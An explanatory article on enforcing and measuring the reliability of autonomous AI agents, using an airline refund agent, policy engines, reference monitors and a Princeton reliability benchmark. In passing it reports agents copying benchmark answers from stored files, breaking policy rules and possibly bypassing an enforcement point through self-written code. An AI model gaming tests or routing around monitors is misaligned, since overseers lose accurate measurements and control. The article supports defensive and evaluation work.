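# Machine-checkable reliability rules for autonomous AI agents

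## What a machine-checkable reliability rule for an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent behaves, as distinct from its average success rate. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) defines it as "the consistent achievement of intended outcomes under stated conditions". The definition also requires the system to stay within limits on safety, security and resource use, and requires evidence that operators know how the system fails and can recover from it.

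A machine-checkable reliability rule states part of what it means for an agent to be reliable, precisely enough for a program to decide whether the agent has met it. For example, "Pay no refund above 500 dollars without a recorded approval" is such a rule if the program can find the amount and the approval, but "Be careful with refunds" is too vague to check. A program can check some rules while the agent is working and stop an action that would break them. Other rules concern how often the agent gets things right, and the program needs records of many finished runs to check them.

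### A refund agent and its three requirements

Suppose an airline lets an agent handle refunds, and a customer writes in about a cancelled flight. The software around the model, usually called the orchestrator, passes the message to the model with a list of four tools, which look up a booking, verify the customer's identity, pay a refund, and hand the case to a member of staff. The model replies with text, which may contain a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. If it does, the orchestrator runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message to the customer.

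A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and results in one run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls it an execution path and divides it into steps, each with a type, an input and an output. In one trace, the refund agent might look up the booking, verify identity, pay 180 dollars and reply. The same complaint could produce a different trace in another run because the model's output is partly random, and nobody can list all the possible traces in advance.

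The airline sets three requirements:

- **R1:** no refund before the agent has verified the customer's identity.
- **R2:** refunds above 500 dollars need human approval.
- **R3:** the agent handles at least 99% of routine cases correctly.

### Instructions and enforcement

The easiest way to apply these requirements is to write them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. This helps. Kaptein and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the distribution over traces: forbidden traces become less likely, but they all remain possible because nothing can block the payment once the model chooses to make it.

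Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, measured such a shift. They gave five models ordinary-looking office requests that would breach company policy, such as sharing an onboarding folder that contained a document restricted to the personnel department. Without policy instructions, the models committed the breach in 286 of 300 risky cases. With general rules in the prompt, they did so in 122, ranging from 15 of 60 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for GPT-5.4 nano. Some of those 122 breaches were hardly disobedience, because the prompt contained the rules but not the facts needed to apply them. A model could know that some documents were restricted but have no way to tell which.

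That excuse only partly applies to a test closer to the airline case. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) ran three frontier models on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks, four times each, with the airline's full written policy in the prompt. A separate program checked each action against a formal version of the same policy. It blocked at least one action over the four runs in 33 of the 150 pairs of task and model (22%). This is not a per-run violation rate, since a block in one of the four runs was enough to count, and some blocks may reflect a formal version stricter than the original text.

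Newer models may follow instructions better, which will be enough for many purposes but probably not for R1. If the instruction fails once in 2,000 refund conversations, an airline with 100,000 such conversations a year should expect about 50 refunds to unverified people. That estimate assumes honest customers. The number could be higher with fraudsters, who can try many wordings and reuse one that works.

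The alternative is to put a check where the model's text turns into an action. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon Web Services, starts from the fact that a model can affect the outside world only through an orchestrator that acts on its text. A program between the two can therefore prevent the payment by blocking the tool call, whatever the model has written.

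An agent still needs to know a policy even when an external guard enforces it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests the agent and the guard separately in a customer-service setting where a refund of up to 500 dollars becomes valid only after the customer has declined a 30-day extension and then a 50% credit. One scenario tests whether the agent offers the credit after the customer declines the extension. Another tests whether the guard stops a premature refund. The guard can block the payment, but it cannot make the agent offer the credit.

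### The parts of a runtime rule

A runtime rule is a condition that a program checks while the agent is working, with a set response if the condition fails. Two pieces of software apply it. The enforcement point is the place in the agent's working loop where the system holds a proposed action and requests a decision. The policy engine is a program separate from the agent that evaluates the rules and returns the decision, for instance allow, deny or escalate. In rough form, R2 looks like this:

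```
moment:     before any call to pay_refund
facts:      amount (from the call), approval (from the staff system)
predicate:  amount > 500 and no approval for this refund
response:   if true, escalate to a human
```

When the agent proposes a refund of 620 dollars, the enforcement point suspends the call and gathers the facts. The engine finds the predicate true and returns "escalate". The case goes to a member of staff, and the payment stays on hold. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), an architecture for governing agents, divides a rule into similar parts and also records the rule's source, such as a clause in a law or contract.

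The predicate is a statement that the engine can evaluate as true or false, and it has to specify what happens in cases that an English sentence leaves to common sense. In *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's guide to a rule language for agents' tool calls, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500. Few people would notice the slip in conversation, but a policy engine will refuse a refund of exactly $500 every time. Kaptein and colleagues want this rigidity because an auditor can later reproduce any decision from the log if the same inputs always produce the same decision.

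To prevent a breach, the engine must evaluate the rule before the agent acts, because afterwards it can only detect one. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an airline that rents its agent from a supplier may have to check afterwards if the supplier shares logs but offers no way to intercept actions. R2 could then only report a breach after the money has gone.

A well-written rule fails most easily when the facts it checks come from the wrong source. In an example from AWS, a discount rule reads the customer's tier from a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter, and the order quantity from the tool call, which the model wrote. For the refund amount, the engine can use the model's own figure, because the payment tool will pay that same amount. But the engine has to take the result of the identity check from the verification tool. If the refund tool instead accepted an argument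 such as "identity verified: yes", the model could fill it in itself, and R1 would again be only an instruction.

The facts that a rule depends on can also be missing. Wu and Gong built an enforcement program with a complete database of people, documents and permissions, then deleted entries at random. With all entries present, the program caught every violation in this part of the experiment. With 90% of them it caught 86.8% on average, and with half of them 51.6%. Refining the rules could not make up the loss. Whether a missing fact blocks a legitimate action or allows a forbidden one depends on how the rule is phrased. Datalog, the rule language that Palumbo and colleagues use, treats any fact that the engine cannot derive as false. Under R1, a lost verification record therefore blocks a legitimate refund, which is inconvenient but safe. If a rule instead blocks refunds to accounts with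 a fraud flag, losing the flag lets the refund through.

A rule's response needs as much thought as its predicate. For R1, the natural response is to deny the call and tell the agent why, so that it can verify the customer and try again. The scheme by Palumbo and colleagues returns such feedback with each denial. In their scheme, a denial overrides any permission, and if no rule applies, the system uses a default chosen by the operator.

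### The reference monitor

This arrangement is half a century older than today's agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on sharing one computer among users with different security clearances. Anderson's panel assumed that a user with legitimate access might be malicious and might run any program. Inspecting every program was hopeless, so the panel proposed controlling what programs could reach. Whenever a program requested data, a device or another program, a single component called the reference monitor would check the request against a list of authorised uses.

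Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. He used them to criticise GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. Most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

The third condition explains why the check belongs outside the language model. Nobody can test a large model completely, but completely testing a few dozen refund rules and the engine that evaluates them is feasible. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that a forbidden action never executes holds only if every relevant action goes through the monitor before it takes effect and the facts supplied to the monitor are accurate. An agent that can write and run its own code might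 contact the payment system directly, bypassing the enforcement point on the refund tool.

The guarantee is also limited to what the policy states. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor meant to hold even when an agent deliberately proposes forbidden calls, but it cannot enforce an unwritten requirement. As written, R2 permits two refunds of 300 dollars on the same booking. If the airline meant to cap the total, it has to write the cap into the policy, and the engine then needs a record of earlier payments.

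### One action at a time, a rate over many runs

A policy engine decides on one proposed action at a time, using whatever history it has kept. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a mechanism can, in principle, enforce only policies of the form "this bad thing never happens", where the steps so far are enough to establish a breach. This is because the mechanism has no information about future steps or about what might have happened in other runs.

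Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it permits no sending in the second. R1 also needs two states, but it restricts the action in the first. The run starts as "unverified", where the monitor permits no refunds, and a successful identity check moves it to "verified", where refunds are allowed. R2 needs less memory, because the monitor can decide from just the proposed call and its approval, if there is one.

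R3 does not fit this form at all. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, separate properties of a single trace from properties of a whole set of traces, which they call hyperproperties. Their example is response time. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a condition that each trace meets or fails by itself. "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is not, since a slow trace is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. R3 has the second form. Let *T* be the set of traces from routine cases, and let *c*(*t*) be 1 if the agent handled the case in trace *t* correctly and 0 if not. R3 then requires

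(1/|*T*|) × Σ *c*(*t*) ≥ 0.99, summing over all *t* in *T*.

A single case, handled correctly or not, does not determine whether this condition is met, so the engine cannot enforce R3 by denying a particular tool call.

| Requirement | Depends on | What shows a breach | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, identity first | Order of steps in one run | One trace, up to the refund call | Deny the call |
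| R2, approval above 500 dollars | A single action | One refund call without approval | Escalate to a human |
| R3, 99% correct | A rate over many runs | A large set of judged traces | Delay release or reduce the agent's autonomy |

An airline could have the engine track the share of cases handled correctly across runs and send every refund to staff once it drops below 99%. This rule is sensible, but it acts only after failures have happened. Somebody must also first supply the values of *c*(*t*), and it may not be clear whether the agent handled a case correctly until the customer complains weeks later. Some failures also contain no action to block. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, it makes no refund call for the enforcement point on the refund tool to check. Schneider found a similar limit for guarantees of service. No monitor can enforce "nobody waits forever",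 because any unfinished run might still satisfy it. With a fixed maximum waiting time, a monitor can detect a breach, but only when it is too late to prevent it. Such a deadline would catch a refund agent that never answers, but it would miss a wrong answer given on time.

Perfect enforcement of R1 and R2 does not by itself bring the agent closer to meeting R3. An agent that never pays a refund satisfies both rules but fails nearly every routine case in which the customer is owed money. Because an engine that blocks everything has no violations, Kaptein and colleagues set the goal as the greatest value from completed tasks within a limit on expected violations. A block can move the refund agent closer to R3 by stopping a mistake that the agent then corrects, or further away by stopping a refund that the customer should have had. The airline has to measure which happens more often, since this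 can't be determined from the rules.

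## Measuring an agent's reliability

The airline has to measure the refund agent's success rate to determine whether it meets R3. But the success rate alone does not show whether the agent fails on the same cases every time, whether rewording a message would make it fail more often, or how much harm its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements for these questions. The Princeton University team looked at how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns, namely consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The team defined twelve metrics for these dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

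Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not use this definition because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for a general-purpose agent, which requests it will receive, or under what conditions it will work. They offer their metrics as a working measure until these questions are settled. The airline has an easier task because refund cases are a narrow field and its records show how often each kind occurs.

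### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. The evaluator runs each of *T* tasks several times and computes *p*(*t*), the share of successful runs on task *t*. The score is

*C*_out = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*(*t*) − 1)², summing over all tasks *t*.

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

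Suppose the airline tests two refund agents by running each one five times on each of five routine cases. Agent A succeeds in four of the five runs on every case, so each case contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Agent B solves four of the cases every time and fails the fifth every time, in which the customer paid partly with a voucher. Each of its cases contributes 1, including the one it never solves.

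| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 20 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Cases solved at least once | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Cases solved every time | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Neither agent meets R3, but B is much more useful to the airline, which can send voucher bookings to staff and let B handle the rest. There is no kind of case that the airline could safely give to A. A looks better only if one counts the cases solved at least once in five attempts, which is more than a customer gets.

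According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the authors' online dashboard, the formula in an earlier preprint wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so Agent A would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers noticed the error, and the conference version corrects it. The corrected score still describes only the observed runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, not 0, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are.

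Two further metrics compare the paths the agent takes. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are. The other compares the order of the actions, using the Levenshtein distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. Each metric is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of runs.

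Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, verifies identity and then pays in one run, but looks up the booking, pays and then verifies identity in another. The frequency metric gives a perfect 1 because the actions are the same. The order metric gives 1/3 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in a sequence of three. But it would also give 1/3 if the agent had instead verified identity, looked up the booking and then paid, which R1 allows. An auditor can see from a low score that the agent's behaviour varies, but needs a rule about order to distinguish a breach from a harmless variation.

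The last consistency metric measures how much an agent's use of resources, such as time, money and calls to outside programs, varies between runs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average of these ratios. Using 1,000 tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request would lower an agent's score.

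### Robustness

The three robustness metrics share one formula, which compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

*R* = min(Acc_changed / Acc_normal, 1).

An evaluator tests fault robustness by making tools time out or return errors. The evaluator tests environment robustness by having tools return the same information in a different format, such as a departure at "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". To test prompt robustness, the evaluator rewords the customer's request without changing its meaning. If a refund agent handles 80% of cases correctly with the original wording and 72% with the new wording, its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9.

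A robustness ratio doesn't show how accurate an agent was to begin with. In the dashboard's table for GAIA, a test of general assistants, Princeton's *Benchmark* lists one agent with 1.00 on all three robustness metrics and an accuracy of 34.4%. None of the robustness tests lowered its accuracy, but it was already wrong about two thirds of the time.

### Predictability

If an agent could flag the cases it was likely to get wrong, the airline could send them to staff. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues prompt the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. Better ways to estimate confidence exist, but most need access to a model's internal probabilities or extra training data, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have.

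Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The evaluator groups the *N* tasks into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence *c*(*b*) in each bin with the success rate *y*(*b*):

*P*_cal = 1 − Σ (*n*(*b*)/*N*) × |*y*(*b*) − *c*(*b*)|, where *n*(*b*) is the number of tasks in bin *b*.

A low score reveals an agent that is, for example, 90% confident but right 55% of the time. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures:

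*P*_AUROC = (pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had higher confidence) / (all such pairs).

Random confidence ratings would give a discrimination score of about 0.5. An agent can do well on calibration and poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. If Agent A stated 80% confidence on every run, its calibration would be perfect, but the airline would not know which refunds to check. An agent that overstated its confidence but had good discrimination would be more useful, because staff could review the cases in which it was least confident.

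*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes using confidence as a signal to proceed, retry, escalate or stop. For the refund agent, the signal would have to come before the payment, because a rating given after the task can only be used to select refunds for later review.

The third metric, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence on a task and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues use it as the score for the whole dimension. Although they aim to separate reliability from accuracy, this score depends on accuracy. An agent that always gave its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.76 if it were right 60% of the time and 0.84 if it were right 80% of the time, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong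 ones in either case.

### Safety, kept out of the average

Compliance, *S*_comp, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint on a fixed list. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent with rules much like R1 and R2. The agent skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference, then changes the booking correctly for the rightful owner. This counts as a violation even though no harm results, because anyone who guessed a booking reference could get past the agent in the same way.

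Harm severity is about how bad the violations are when they occur:

*S*_harm = 1 − (average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation).

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. The average severity covers only tasks with violations, so clean runs do not lower it. The safety score is 1 − (1 − *S*_comp) × (1 − *S*_harm), where 1 − *S*_comp is the probability of a violation and 1 − *S*_harm is its expected severity.

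The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look excellent. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, so a gain elsewhere cannot make up for it.

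Averaging safety into an overall reliability score can hide broken constraints. Princeton's dashboard page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke at least one constraint in 6.4% of simulated airline conversations, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 0.96. The model's overall reliability, which excludes safety, is 0.89. Including safety as a fourth equal part would have raised it to 0.90.

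### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including airline refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

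The protocol called for five runs of each task. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. Some variation remains even then, for example from rounding and server load. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The team also changed the format of tool inputs and outputs and injected faults into tool calls with probability 0.2. GPT-4o then read the traces and judged the violations.

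Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and the parts of it developed very differently:

- **Better:** calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer constraints.
- **Little changed:** outcome consistency remained low. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.
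- **High already:** most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but their sensitivity to rephrasing varied widely.

Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. Neither R1 nor R2 covers this, so the refund agent could pay a verified customer $300 instead of the $180 owed and still satisfy both rules.

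The dashboard gives scores for individual models. The figures below are all for the checked τ-bench tasks. They come from the page on GPT-5.5, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for the Google models, from Princeton's *Provider*.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Compliance | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
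| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 was right far more often than GPT-5.2 but only slightly more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent than its predecessor, but its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Reliability also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* summary for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, averaged over outcomes, paths and resources. An airline therefore can't assume that a reliability score from a general benchmark applies to refunds.

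As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no models released after May, so these results don't cover newer models, which may do better.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Small differences between two models mean little, and the trend across all 15 models is better evidence. The paper specifies five runs per task, but the dashboard's τ-bench figures are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three on each of 26 tasks), while no number of successes in 130 runs (five on each) rounds to 79.5%. If there were three runs per task, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, and the drop in compliance comes from one additional run with a violation.

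Overall reliability has improved slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, has little room to improve. Princeton reports an average robustness of at least 0.92 for 12 of the 15 agents. Consistency has much more room to improve, so its slow progress is more informative.

The high scores for fault robustness are less reassuring than they look, because the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1. With faults injected into 20% of tool calls, an agent would see an error in about 2% of them. An airline testing how its agent copes with a failing payment system should ensure the failures reach the agent.

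Errors in the benchmark also affect the scores. Princeton measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at 52.8% and its calibration at 0.56 on the original 50 airline tasks, compared with 71.8% and 0.77 on the checked tasks. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. On GAIA, agents could score well on accuracy and consistency without solving the tasks, because they could copy the correct answers from a stored file or from websites that host the benchmark. Princeton found both routes and blocked them for the final version.

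Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents face. They used only one orchestrator for each benchmark, and another might give different results. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, and the study includes no deliberate attacks. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, which may be unreliable, and evaluators can disagree about the same run. The airline can avoid this last problem for R1 and R2, because a program can find the order of steps, the amount and the approval in the trace.

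The metrics can also be gamed. An agent that refuses every refund would score a perfect 1 for outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues warn that good scores could create a false sense of security or be used to justify a premature release. They want the metrics to supplement human oversight, monitoring and testing in isolation.

With those cautions, they recommend that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be acceptable if a person reviews its work, but not if its output takes effect directly. They also want developers to optimise explicitly for reliability, and evaluators to repeat their tests as tools and data change.

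### Whether better models would make these metrics unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, since an agent that is always right is consistent by definition and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that benchmarks get harder as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as A and B.

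The objection applies to outcome consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with accuracy *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)², which it reaches when every task has the same success rate. At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, so Agent A is as inconsistent as its accuracy allows. At the 99% accuracy R3 requires, the minimum is 0.96. Once the refund agent meets R3 on a set of test cases, its outcome consistency on those cases adds almost no information.

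Even 100% accuracy doesn't show that an agent is safe. τ-bench counts a run as successful if the final state of the database is right, so a refund agent that paid every customer the correct amount without checking identity would have perfect accuracy while breaking R1 every time. High accuracy on the original wording also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy when customers phrase their requests differently. If the agent fails in 1% of cases, the airline will also want to know how serious those failures are, because sending a refund to the wrong person is worse than sending a clumsy reply.

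Another objection is that some of these qualities are not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give varied answers, and an agent that can take several paths may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can reweight or drop metrics to suit the application. For example, an airline might reasonably ignore variation in the order of harmless lookups but require consistent refund decisions.

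### Recoverability and governability

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) keep the four dimensions and add recoverability and governability. Recoverability concerns whether the system and its operators can repair the damage after a failure. Governability concerns whether people can keep the agent within its authority and stop it. They compare the agent to a junior operator with carefully specified duties, but say its permissions should be as tight as those of an untrusted program.

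They also recommend reporting the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* runs, as in the last row of the table for Agents A and B. Unlike outcome consistency, this share doesn't rise when an agent fails a task every time. They think an agent should count as reliable if it recognises that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a person. For R3, the airline would have to decide in advance which handovers count as correct, since an agent that passed every case to staff would otherwise score 100%.

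Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They also say that the evidence can become outdated. If the airline changes the model, the prompt or the refund tool, it has to retest whatever the change might affect.

Suppose the payment tool times out after the money has left, and the refund agent tries again. The customer receives 180 dollars twice. A test of fault robustness would record one wrong result, whether the airline gets the second payment back within an hour or never. To measure recoverability, a tester could inject this fault and record how often the system notices the duplicate, how long the correction takes and how much money remains lost. To measure governability, the tester could order the agent to stop during a batch of refunds and count the payments that still go out.

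## Setting thresholds that a finite number of tests can support

The airline now has to turn its measurements into rules. Each rule's form depends on what a program needs to evaluate it, which may be one proposed action, a large set of finished runs, or the agent's own estimate of its chance of success.

| Form of rule | Metrics that suit it | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check on each action | Compliance | Deny a refund call if nobody has verified the customer's identity |
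| Release threshold over many runs | Consistency of outcomes, paths and resources; robustness to faults, new formats and rewording; harm severity | Release only if prompt robustness is at least 0.95 |
| Trigger for handing over to a person | Confidence, provided that calibration and discrimination are good | Send the case to staff if confidence is below 80% |

Some metrics fit more than one row. The engine checks compliance on each call, but the airline can also require a minimum compliance rate in tests, which show how often the agent would break a rule without the engine. Resource consistency is a statistic over many runs, but a cap of 20 tool calls per conversation is easy to check on each call.

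The handover trigger also depends on earlier tests of the agent's confidence. If those tests show good discrimination but poor calibration, Rabanser and colleagues suggest letting the agent act on the half of its cases where it is most confident and sending the rest to people.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Older engineering fields set their thresholds by how much harm a failure would do. The US rule for large aircraft, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", a hazardous one "extremely remote" and a major one "remote". It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, covers calculating the average probability of failure per flight hour. Rabanser and colleagues cite the circular for a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

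Engineers derived that figure from accident records. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that aircraft in the 1970s had roughly four accidents per million hours, about a tenth of which engineers attributed to aircraft systems. They aimed to reduce these to less than one per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill people, each may occur at most once per billion hours to stay within that limit.

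IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that rarely acts, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail dangerously on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at SIL 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, the limits are one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, which is the lower end of the SIL 4 range for on-demand functions, not the upper limit.

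R3 is far looser. It allows 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 routine cases a year, while even SIL 1 limits a continuous function to less than one dangerous failure in 11 years. The difference is reasonable as long as the airline can correct most of its mistakes the next day. Money paid to an impostor is harder to recover, so R1 should have a much stricter target than R3.

Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing alone, because the test would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and rely on redundancy. If either of two systems can fly the aircraft, and each fails in 1 of 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently. A language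 model has no parts with known failure rates, so the airline has to rely on tests for whatever the model decides by itself.

### How many runs a threshold needs

An agent with a true success rate of *a* succeeds in all of *n* independent runs with probability *a*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of five runs. Five successes in five runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 55%.

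For *n* runs without a failure, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*). To support R3 the airline needs this bound to reach 0.99, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 runs.

| Runs, all successful | Success rate they show at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/*n*. Confirming a limit of one unverified refund in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 such runs. For R1, it takes less work to have the policy engine block unverified refunds and to test the engine.

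One failure raises the number of runs required for R3 from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. The airline should choose the number of runs before it starts, because adding runs after each failure until the result looks good enough gives a weak agent extra chances to pass.

The 299-run test also often fails good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% meets R3 comfortably, but it has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. An agent with a 99.9% success rate has a 74% chance. The airline needs about 1,940 runs, with up to 12 failures allowed, to pass the 99.5% agent about 80% of the time and a 99% agent no more than 5% of the time. A test needs more runs when the threshold is close to the agent's true success rate.

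These figures assume that the airline draws the test cases at random from its routine cases and runs each one once. If it runs 60 cases five times each, it has 300 runs, but a very consistent agent will mostly repeat its earlier results. If every repeat gives the same result, 300 successes provide no more evidence than 60, which is enough to show a success rate of only 95%. Public benchmarks have the same problem. Even a perfect score on 130 runs, five on each of the 26 checked airline tasks in τ-bench, would show at most 97.7%, and less if runs of the same task tend to agree.

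Retesting weakens the evidence too. An agent with a true rate of exactly 99% passes the 299-run test by luck about one time in 20. A team that adjusts the prompt and retests, for ten attempts in total, has about a 40% chance of at least one pass even if the agent never improves. A handover trigger increases the number of test cases needed. If the airline requires 99% success on the cases the agent keeps, and the agent keeps half of them, the test needs about 600 cases to include 299 that count.

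Some testing tools build in this arithmetic. In *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after each change, an agent passes only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the threshold, so an observed rate of 99% is not enough to meet a 99% threshold.

Other schemes state a threshold without saying how much testing it needs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes separate release thresholds for each kind of rule. It measures reliability with pass^*k*, the share of test scenarios in which the agent succeeds in all *k* runs. The sample contract requires 100% for rules on safety and when to abstain, and at least 95% for rules on quality. Song wants a threshold for each rule because an average can hide a new fault. For example, a release might raise accuracy from 86% to 91% while adding a 4% failure rate on a compliance rule.

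If *k* is 5 and every scenario is equally hard, the 95% threshold corresponds to a success rate of about 99% per run. The 100% threshold is less strict than it sounds. With 20 safety scenarios, it requires 100 runs without a failure, which can show only that the success rate per run is at least 97%. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but does not test it in a controlled experiment.

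A tester can sometimes stop early by examining results as they arrive. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compares Abraham Wald's sequential test with a common formula for setting a fixed sample size. Wald's test needs about 58 sessions to distinguish an agent that is 95% reliable from one that is 85% reliable, while the formula requires 184 to estimate the rate within ten percentage points. Wald's test is valid only if the airline fixes the stopping rule in advance.

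### How errors add up over steps

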